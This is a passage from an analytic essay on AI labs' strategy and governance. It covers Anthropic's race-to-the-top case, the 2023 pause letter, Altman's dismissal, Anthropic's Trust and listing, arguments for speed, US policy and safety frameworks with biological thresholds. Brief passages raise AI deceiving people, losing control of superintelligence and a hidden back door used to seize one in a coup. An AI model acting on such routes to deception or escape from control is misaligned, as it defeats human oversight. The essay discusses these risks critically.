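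If the newcomer instead always takes complete precautions while the two older teams stay at half precautions, it wins only about 4% of races, because precautions slow it down, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 48%. In this model, a careful company barely reduces the risk through its own products, so the case for founding Anthropic depends heavily on the race to the top, in which the company leads its rivals to take more precautions.

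Amodei's main evidence for it comes from hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since a few researchers can be very valuable to an AI company. But he names neither the practices nor the companies, and he is not a neutral witness. Better evidence would be a dated practice that began at Anthropic, a rival that later adopted it despite some disadvantage to itself, and testimony from inside the rival about why.

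The best early test of restraint went rather badly. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022, and says it held the model back for safety research because it didn't want to speed up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. A year later, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's leaders had heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told their staff to launch one within weeks. If this is right, Anthropic's work prompted OpenAI to launch a chatbot even though Anthropic had held back its own. However, the report relies on anonymous employees, and OpenAI might have released a chatbot soon anyway.

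Safety frameworks support Amodei's argument better. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a similar document in December. It is still uncertain whether Anthropic's example prompted OpenAI's document, because the British government had asked leading developers for their safety policies before its AI summit in November.

Amodei admits "a real tension" in the strategy. A company has more influence over others if it leads, but leading also accelerates the field. He adds that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Such sacrifices would show that the company is sincere, but not that others followed.

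### The letter asking for a six-month pause

People who doubted that competitors would restrain each other could ask them all to stop at the same time. On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available to the public. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

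The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the developers did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signatories did not ask for a halt to AI research in general.

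The letter clearly called for a pause but did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", which could refer to computing power or to test scores. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing it had used for GPT-4, so a rival that wanted to comply would have had to guess where the limit was. The letter also did not explain what should happen if the six months passed without agreement on protocols.

No major developer announced a pause. Altman said in April 2023 that the letter calling for one lacked technical detail, but added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have done roughly what the signatories wanted, though for its own reasons and without letting anyone verify it. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July.

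Critics also attacked the letter for opposing reasons. Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute and three co-authors, whose research the letter cites, objected that it focused on imaginary future minds and neglected people AI companies were already harming. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs.

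Amodei still thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. He favours slowing down in 2026 because the models are different. His objection to a 2023 pause is serious if the purpose was alignment research, but weaker against the letter's plan to write safety protocols and arrange for outsiders to audit them. Neither task requires a model that can deceive people, so both could have been done before such models arrived.

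The letter helped make the subject respectable. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not commit them to anything, which probably explains why the heads of three competing laboratories could sign it.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to restrain the company. It could remove the chief executive or one of its own members by majority vote, and Microsoft had no say despite its investment. In November 2023 the six directors were Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and three people from outside the company: the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the policy researcher Helen Toner.

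On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this hindered its work, and that they had lost confidence in him. They gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day.

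Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the board to reverse its decision. The board instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. According to press reports, it also approached Amodei about taking over and merging the two companies, but he declined. Sutskever later confirmed in sworn testimony that the directors had discussed a merger. The proposed merger may be the closest anyone has come to carrying out the Charter's promise to join forces with a careful rival, although the board was responding to a leadership crisis rather than to imminent AGI.

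By Monday morning Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

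The employees also claimed that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". The remark has some basis in the Charter, which treats the mission as fulfilled if others build AGI well. In practice, though, the staff would have gone to Microsoft, which already had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology, and continued their research under an ordinary board with no duty to humanity.

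Late on Tuesday the two sides reached an agreement. Altman returned as chief executive, though not yet as a director. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer seat.

### Safety, candour or control

Shear, who asked the board about its reasons before taking over as chief executive, wrote that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff much the same. Many people had assumed that the directors acted to stop something dangerous, and Toner had given them some reason to think so. In a research paper published that October, she and two co-authors contrasted Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude with OpenAI's hurried release of ChatGPT,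 and Altman complained to her about the paper.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board and finished in March 2024, after dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board the day OpenAI published the summary. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the directors who received it had taken office as part of the deal that brought him back, so the summary warrants some caution.

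The evidence that candour was the main issue is stronger, and some of it comes from people who had been close to Altman. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. Altman's defenders think the same material shows ordinary management failings. Most of the examples come from people who had voted to dismiss him.

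The directors were also struggling over control of the board. Three had left earlier in 2023, and those who remained could not agree on replacements. After Toner's paper appeared, Altman talked to other directors about removing her, and some of them came to believe that he had misrepresented their colleagues' views. The board had only six members, so one more departure could have decided who controlled it.

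The board's concern about Altman's candour is the best-supported explanation for his dismissal, though it is hard to separate from the others. A part-time board learns about safety tests and release dates largely from the chief executive. If it can't rely on what he tells it, it can't judge whether the company is serving its mission, even when no particular model worries it. This was roughly Toner's argument.

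The episode is an imperfect test of whether a mission can override commercial interests, because the directors had not asked OpenAI to delay a product or turn down money. They also greatly weakened their position by refusing to explain themselves to staff who might have listened. Still, their legal authority was as complete as any company is likely to grant, and no court overturned it. They gave way because the employees could leave and Microsoft could hire them. The employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Some surely signed out of loyalty to Altman or because colleagues had, but there is no way to tell how many.

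### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic had by then chosen a different way to protect its mission. As a public benefit corporation, it had to consider the public interest, but its directors decided how much weight to give it. The founders wanted to change who chose those directors, so in 2023 they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that brings it no money but lets it elect and remove some of the directors.

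*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article by lawyers who helped design the Trust, explains that the trustees would first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the Trust can block such decisions, but what Anthropic has published suggests it could do so only through the directors it elects. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves either.

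Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones after consulting the company. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation and chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist. None of them made a career in AI safety research. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The move was not improper, but trustees are less independent if they might later work for Anthropic.

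Anthropic's listing on Nasdaq changed the balance of power again. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, explains who elected the board before the listing. *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* (HeadTopics) describes the new arrangement.

| Who fills the seven seats | Before the listing, from loops | After the listing, from HeadTopics |
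|---|---|---|
| The Trust alone | 4, of which 1 was vacant | 3 |
| The Trust, if the board's nominating committee consents | 0 | 1 |
| Other stockholders | 3 (2 elected by common and 1 by preferred stockholders) | 3, with the co-founders casting 50.1% of the votes |

The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, but it can neither appoint nor remove the fourth without the nominating committee. Accounts such as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) leave out this condition, which matters because a board majority takes four votes. The founders will probably control the committee, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei sits on it. Even before the listing, the Trust had no working majority because one of its seats had been empty since May. That left three directors on each side,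 and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

The founders' votes come from a single Class F share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, however many shares the public owns. A majority of the seven co-founders decides how to vote the share. Outside investors therefore can't outvote the founders or replace the Trust's directors, which protects Anthropic from an ordinary shareholder revolt.

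It is less clear who can overrule the Trust. Anthropic's 2023 announcement described a failsafe that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In October 2026, loops read the company's certificate of incorporation and found no such failsafe, so the provision is presumably in the agreement that governs the Trust, which Anthropic had not published. After reading the registration statement, the blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees vote on such matters through Class E stock, largely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

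In 2023, OpenAI's employees could defeat their board only by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic's employees, if thezvi is right, can defeat the Trust with a vote, provided the founders agree. The pledges to charity may make them care less about their own wealth than OpenAI's staff did, though a higher share price would still give their charities more. The arrangement makes a sudden crisis less likely. It also makes the Trust a much better check on investors than on the founders, at least until most of the founders have left, when their share expires along with the employees' and the Trust will matter more.

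Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to make sure Anthropic's systems are safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure. The company has enough money to take its time for a while. It had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79 billion more from the offering, while $70 billion of purchases and leases were due within a year. But The Tech Portal puts its total commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. Anthropic can pay for those only if its revenue keeps growing very quickly, which will require it to keep releasing models that customers prefer to OpenAI's.

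## 2023 to 2025: the case for speed and scale

The best-known text arguing for speed, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), appeared a month before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Andreessen named stagnation as the enemy and described a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology, under names such as existential risk, tech ethics and risk management. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups and so profits if his advice is followed. He insisted that his philosophy was neither political nor utopian, but Meyer (2023) disputed both claims in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

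Altman had made a more worried case for building in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. He wrote that the company would act as if the risks of AGI were existential but would keep releasing stronger models. Together, the two texts contain five independent arguments for speed, so someone can accept that delay harms people and still doubt that China is about to overtake the United States.

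### Delay costs lives and growth

Andreessen believes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he calls deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His examples include deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. The core of the argument is right. About 60 million people die each year. If a future AI would cut that number by a tenth, a six-month delay would mean about 3 million more deaths, and a regulator who counts only the accidents she prevents would miss them.

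But the same arithmetic can also favour delay. About 8 billion people are alive, so 3 million deaths are equivalent to a change of 0.04 percentage points in the chance that everyone dies. A six-month delay that lowered the risk of extinction by more than this would save lives on balance, even without counting future generations. If AI would prevent nearly all deaths rather than a tenth of them, the delay would have to lower the risk by more than about 0.4 points.

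Whether to wait therefore depends mostly on how large the risk is and whether waiting reduces it. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, lists estimates of the risk from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. Dario Amodei's is 10 to 25%, including the risk from deliberate misuse. If LeCun is right, delaying AI to prevent extinction does only harm. If Amodei is right, and AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, removing a two-hundredth of the risk would more than make up for a six-month delay. Developers would still have to use the time to achieve that reduction.

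Andreessen also treats AI as a single thing that people can have sooner or later. Self-driving cars don't need a chatbot that can break into computer networks, so holding back the chatbot would lose only the lives that it alone would have saved. A delay of a few months might not lose even those, since a new drug still has to go through years of trials. 404 Media objected that he was fighting a strawman, because most reasonable people like technology in the abstract but disagree about particular technologies and the terms on which companies release them.

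His argument about growth is more systematic. He says growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that it must come from technology. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its value, while the rest goes to society. This is a good reason to expect AI companies' customers to gain far more than their shareholders. But the estimate is an average over past inventions, so it is little help in judging one that might do enormous damage on rare occasions.

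Andreessen is least convincing on jobs. He claims that comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by trading with others, guarantees high employment whatever machines can do. The principle does imply that people would have something to sell, but the pay might be too low to live on. Amadori and colleagues note that he has speculated elsewhere that venture capital might be the only occupation to survive if AI did everything else.

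### Releasing in small steps

OpenAI argues that a gradual transition to AGI is safer than a sudden one, which would leave only one chance to get things right. The company learns from each release how people use and misuse a model, and the public and legislators can come to understand the technology while the stakes are low. It expects planning without this experience to go badly, because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong.

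The reaction to ChatGPT is decent evidence for this. Researchers had been writing about the risks of language models for years, but many governments took an interest only after their citizens started using one. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, Britain had convened an international summit on AI safety.

The argument depends on two conditions. The first is that mistakes show up quickly and do limited damage, which is true of a chatbot that insults its users but not of a model that helps someone start a pandemic. The second is that people have enough time to respond between steps. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. If responding takes three years and a new model arrives every year, each response will come after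 the model it addresses has been superseded.

OpenAI has used both slow and fast versions of step-by-step deployment. In 2019 it released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version. In 2025 it attributed that caution to a belief it no longer held, that AGI would arrive in a single leap. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected. According to The Decoder, he considers the GPT-2 release an early example of step-by-step deployment, and a careful one given what people knew at the time. He saw the steps as a way to slow down, but a company moving fast, with a release every few months, can describe its approach in the same words.

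OpenAI said it would "significantly change" its plans if releases began to do more harm than good, for example by helping malicious actors or accelerating an unsafe race. It did not say how much harm would be enough or who would measure it. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to an oil company that has no regrets about the past and no plans to stop drilling, but promises to do excellent work on climate change at some unspecified time. The essay mainly warns that commercial interest would lead such a company to wait for a final proof of danger that never comes. The comparison is slightly unfair because OpenAI also supported independent audits before release and public standards for stopping a training run, though in February 2023 these were also mostly plans for later.

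### Competition against concentrated power

Andreessen holds that markets prevent monopolies, and he lists regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage, among his enemies. He had some reason to worry, because in May 2023 Altman suggested to the US Senate that a new agency license the most capable models. If getting a licence took a team of lawyers, the requirement would inconvenience OpenAI but could put a start-up out of business.

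OpenAI says that wide access helps to decentralise power. Mark Zuckerberg went further in 2024, when he said Meta published the weights of its Llama models partly to prevent a few companies from holding the power. A year later, he promised everyone a "personal superintelligence".

Access to a model is different from control over it, though. A hospital that builds its records system on OpenAI's model depends on OpenAI's prices and terms. If it downloads the weights of an open model instead, it can run the model without depending on the supplier, but so can a criminal. Very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so at most a handful of companies compete at the frontier.

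A competitive AI market might not last. Amadori and colleagues describe a common view among those who expect superintelligence soon, which is that once AI does most AI research, the best AI will improve fastest, so even a small lead will keep growing until nobody can catch up. If this is right, competition will eventually give way to a monopoly, and hurrying will bring that about sooner. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, extra competitors also usually make every team less careful, which is another reason to doubt the case for competition.

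The argument from competition is strongest against rules that protect incumbents. It does not fully justify speed, because a market with many AI developers could stay competitive even if all of them were slow.

### A rival state must not lead

Andreessen noticed early how well this argument works. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), he said that conversations about AI policy in Washington change once China comes up, and people suddenly want American AI companies to succeed. He thinks the Chinese leadership sees AI as a way to control its population and wants to export the same methods to other governments.

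Someone could share his view of the Chinese government and still question his conclusion, which also depends on the assumptions that China would take the lead if American companies slowed down, that the lead would matter for a long time, and that hurrying does not create an equally bad danger at home. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model at the time. Supporters of speed took this as proof that the United States had no time to lose. It was also evidence that years of American speed had produced a lead of only a few months, and that rivals could follow cheaply.

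A country that is twelve months ahead can spend six months on testing and still be first, so someone who cares about safety may reasonably want the more careful side to lead. But the lead does nothing for safety if that side is unwilling to give up any of it. A lead can also disappear overnight if a spy copies the model weights, so security is at least as urgent as speed.

Amadori and colleagues also point out that winning might endanger the winner's own democracy. Whoever controlled a superintelligence could ignore courts and elections, and an engineer might use a hidden back door to seize it in a coup.

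### Stopping now and jumping later

In his February 2023 statement, Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest course was for AGI to come soon and then develop slowly. Part of the reason was "compute overhang", meaning computing power that exists but nobody has yet used to train a model. If developers paused while chip makers carried on, the first model afterwards would be a much bigger step than usual.

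An example shows when this is true. Suppose the computing power used for the largest training run normally grows fourfold a year, close to the research group Epoch AI's 2024 estimate. A developer that trains a new model every six months then uses twice as much computing power each time. If all developers stop training for two years but keep expanding their chip purchases as before, the next model uses 16 times as much as the last. If they also stop expanding their purchases, the increase comes only from better chips for the same money. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the next model uses twice as much as the last, the same increase as without a pause.

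A pause in training would probably discourage some spending on chips, so the actual effect should be somewhere in between. Researchers could also find better methods through small experiments during the pause, which would add to the jump. Even so, limiting how quickly developers scale up afterwards would be a fairly simple remedy. OpenAI itself thought the most advanced projects might one day need to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models.

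OpenAI's later conduct also fits badly with the argument. Someone who mainly feared an overhang would want fewer spare chips, but in February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand global chip production.

### Stargate and shorter tests

On 21 January 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1, Altman announced Stargate at the White House with President Trump, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle. The new company intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI, $100 billion of it immediately. OpenAI promised that this would secure American leadership in AI, create hundreds of thousands of jobs and benefit all of humanity. Elon Musk replied that the partners didn't have the money. Much of the $500 billion depended on loans and investors that the partners had yet to find.

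In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five more American sites, which brought planned capacity to nearly 7 of the 10 gigawatts they wanted. In November Altman put OpenAI's total computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. He expected its annualised revenue to reach just over $20 billion by the end of the year.

A company that believes in moving fast becomes obliged to once it spends on this scale. Suppose it pays $50 billion for a data centre that loses its value evenly over five years. That is a loss of about $190 million a week, so a ten-week delay to a model costs $1.9 billion if the machines sit idle. The machines would usually have other work, such as running older models, but the company still needs customers who pay for better models, and its lenders expect repayment on schedule even if safety work delays a release. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite earlier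 research on national AI strategies that found a similar "lock-in", with pressure to earn returns on investments and fulfil promises.

OpenAI's release schedule suggests that time for testing shrank. The company spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that staff had squeezed the main tests for catastrophic risks from GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date. OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers of OpenAI's newest models were getting days instead of the months they had once had. OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation is surely part of the explanation, but automated tests are best at finding problems that someone has already thought of. One former tester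 of GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

### State laws, Paris and the Action Plan

Governments adopted much of the case for speed in 2025. Three days into his second term, Trump signed an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev read it as a marked shift towards accelerationist and nationalist language that presents regulation mainly as an obstacle to American supremacy.

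The change of tone became obvious in Paris in February 2025. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain's in 2023 had been the AI Safety Summit. The US vice-president, J. D. Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. The French organisers had chosen their theme long before Vance took office, so the change was not all due to him.

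In the United States, the main dispute was over state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI regulations for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light national rules over separate state ones. Meta set up its own political funds. Leading the Future's first public target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety bill for frontier developers.

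The companies reasonably complained that fifty different sets of state rules would be expensive to follow, and Congress is the natural place to set a single standard. But Congress had not passed one, so blocking the states would have left most frontier development with no specific rules. In 2023 OpenAI said it wanted public standards and government insight into large training runs. In August 2024 it opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which contained versions of both, arguing that such rules should be federal.

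The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It contains more than 90 recommendations under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan recommends that agencies remove rules that hold AI back, speed up permits for data centres and power lines, encourage open models and export American AI to allies. It also recommends that they consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend discretionary money. This could discourage some state regulation, which the Senate had refused to restrict by law.

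The plan is less one-sided than its title suggests. It says that developers do not fully understand how their models work, and recommends research into interpreting and controlling them. It also directs a government centre to test frontier models for national security risks, and calls for tighter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. But none of these measures would by itself delay a model. The plan includes many steps to speed up development and does not specify any condition under which the country should slow down.

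### What three manifestos have in common

Oldenburg and Papyshev offer the closest academic reading of texts like Andreessen's. They asked how stories about AI risk limit the choices that governments consider. They chose one prominent source from each of three groups and read a text that sets out its basic position. For people worried about extinction, they read *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For critical scholars, who concentrate on present harms such as surveillance and discrimination, they read the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (2022). The accelerationists had few formal organisations, so Andreessen's manifesto represents them.

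They then compared the views in the texts on four dimensions: which future to hope for or fear, which social order and values to support, what role science and technology play, and how far people can still change the outcome. The groups disagree on the first three largely as expected. On science, for example, Andreessen celebrates the self-improving AI that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute dreads.

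They argue that all three texts are deterministic, which is their main finding on the fourth dimension and in the study overall. Each text presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy, whether that is a global off switch, free markets or grassroots activism. Andreessen praises individual freedom yet allows only one route to prosperity. Oldenburg and Papyshev think this determinism narrows the debate, and would prefer governments to run pilot schemes, record actual harms and adjust the rules as they learn.

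The paper's finding of determinism seems right about Andreessen but less so about the others. "This will end badly unless we act" is a conditional prediction, as is almost every call for political action. It would be deterministic only if acting made no difference. The paper's own remedy is rather close to OpenAI's argument for small steps, except that public bodies would do the learning instead of a company. It has the same difficulty with irreversible mistakes. The paper discusses this objection, using nuclear safety as an example of learning from accidents, but leaves open whether the comparison holds for AI.

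Three texts are a very small sample. The study describes itself as a snapshot and does not report whether other readers would have classified the passages in the same way. Choosing a different text to represent the accelerationists, such as OpenAI's planning statement, would have made them look much milder. None of the three texts comes from a frontier developer. The study also did not trace how ideas reach officials, so the resemblance between the manifesto and the 2025 executive order may reflect influence, lobbying or simply a shared dislike of regulation.

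### A race without a finish line

Amadori and colleagues sort people by their predictions about AI rather than their values. People who hold the "dominance doctrine" expect the first to build superintelligence to be able to disarm everyone else. Those who hold the "extinction doctrine" expect humanity to lose control of such a system. Those who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over many jobs but leave states and economies recognisable.

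Two of the four authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and the other two work for the AI company Conjecture. Their sympathies may have shaped the categories. They place the optimists in the replacement doctrine, whose definition rules out AI that changes everything for the better, although Andreessen expects AI to expand human abilities to "unimagined heights". They admit that many experts fit more than one doctrine. They cite Amodei as a source for the dominance doctrine and as an example of the replacement doctrine, and they list his estimate of catastrophic risk under extinction.

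The taxonomy still helps clarify what people mean by "winning", which supporters of the race rarely explain. The first two columns of the table below summarise the paper's account, and the other two are inferences from it.

| Doctrine | What the first developer gains | When the race ends | What would be too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lasting military and economic superiority | When one side can disable its rivals | Any pace at which the leader might lose control |
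| Extinction | Nothing, because it loses control too | When anyone builds uncontrolled superintelligence | Any pace at which capability outruns control |
| Replacement | An ordinary economic advantage | Never | Change that workers and institutions cannot absorb |

The Action Plan mixes the first and third meanings. It compares AI to the space race, which had a clear finish when astronauts landed on the Moon. But it also calls for the United States to "achieve and maintain" unchallenged technological dominance, and maintaining dominance requires racing indefinitely. Elsewhere it says the winner will be whoever has the largest AI ecosystem, which suggests market share.

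Officials could defend either restricting or allowing chip sales to China as a way to win the AI race, depending on what winning means. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government would let it resume sales of its H20 AI chip to China, three months after restricting them. If winning means having the most capable AI, the decision helped China. If it means that the world runs on American technology, the decision was a sensible way to keep Chinese developers dependent on an American supplier.

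Andreessen has the same difficulty. He distinguishes finite games, which someone wins, from infinite games, in which the players keep going, and calls markets the ultimate infinite game. But he also warns that technologically weak democracies will lose to autocracies, which sounds like a finite game. OpenAI described defeat more specifically, but in a rather self-serving way. In its March 2025 advice on the Action Plan, it told the White House that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American companies could not train on copyrighted works.

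According to a report described by The Decoder, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft combined the Charter's definition of AGI with a requirement that the system generate at least $100 billion in profit. Profit is easy to measure, but a company can increase it by raising its prices. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI.

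The phrase "too fast" has received even less attention. It has no obvious meaning for Andreessen, who wants intelligence and energy to keep growing to infinity. OpenAI came closer to defining it when it wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase, but it gave no unit for either. Computing power could have served as a rough unit. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team for controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

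## 2023 to 2025: safety frameworks turn restraint into thresholds

Under a safety framework, a developer checks whether each model has a particular dangerous ability and whether the safeguards against that ability are ready, so it does not have to measure safety progress in general. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, drawing on ideas from ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests models and later became METR. By December 2025, twelve companies had safety frameworks.

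### From a harm to a hold

Most frameworks follow the same five steps.

1. The developer names a harm it wants to prevent, such as a terrorist attack with a biological weapon.
2. It sets a capability threshold, which is the ability a model would need to make that harm much more likely.
3. It tests its models for that ability, ideally without the training that makes them refuse dangerous requests.
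4. It lists the safeguards that a model above the threshold needs. Some protect the weights from thieves, and others stop customers from misusing the model.
5. If the safeguards are not ready, it holds back the release and, for the worst dangers, stops training too.

A company can promise all this without agreeing with anyone about how dangerous AI is or when the danger will arrive. If dangerous abilities are decades away, the company gives up little until then. The 2023 letter called for everyone to stop for six months from a fixed date, whatever their models could do, which is much harder to sign up to. Anthropic also meant the threat of a pause to encourage safety work, since engineers who wanted to keep training would have to solve the safety problem first.

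These safety frameworks depend on tests of what a model can do. A model that fails a test might pass it with better prompts or tools, and Anthropic (2023) conceded that nobody can yet determine the true upper limit of a model's abilities.

### A biological threshold, from wording to decision

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. A chess program is ASL-1. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because it could give some information useful for biological weapons, but too unreliably to matter in practice. The restrictions that might seriously burden Anthropic began at ASL-3.

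The harm was a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it "would substantially increase the risk" of someone deliberately causing such a catastrophe, compared with access to search engines and textbooks. It would also reach ASL-3 if extra training costing less than 1% of the original training could make it that dangerous. Anthropic added this second condition because someone who stole the model could remove its refusals for about that much.

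Anthropic promised to test for the next level every three months and whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. It also aimed to make the tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would start. If the danger started at 6 units, for example, the tests would trigger at 1. A model that passed at 0.9 units would be tested again at 3.6 and fail, well before it reached 6. However, the sixfold margin was an estimate about models that nobody had built yet.

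If a model failed a test and the ASL-3 security measures were not in place, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it found that the test had been too strict, it could write a new one and continue training once its board had approved the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Some provision like this is necessary because tests can be wrong, but it let the company that wanted to continue training judge whether its own test was wrong. If the model really was close to ASL-3, training could not resume until the security measures were ready. If the model was already past ASL-3, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

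A model also had to pass a separate test before release. World-class experts would spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each topic trying to get seriously dangerous help from the model with its safeguards on, and the model could be released only if they failed.

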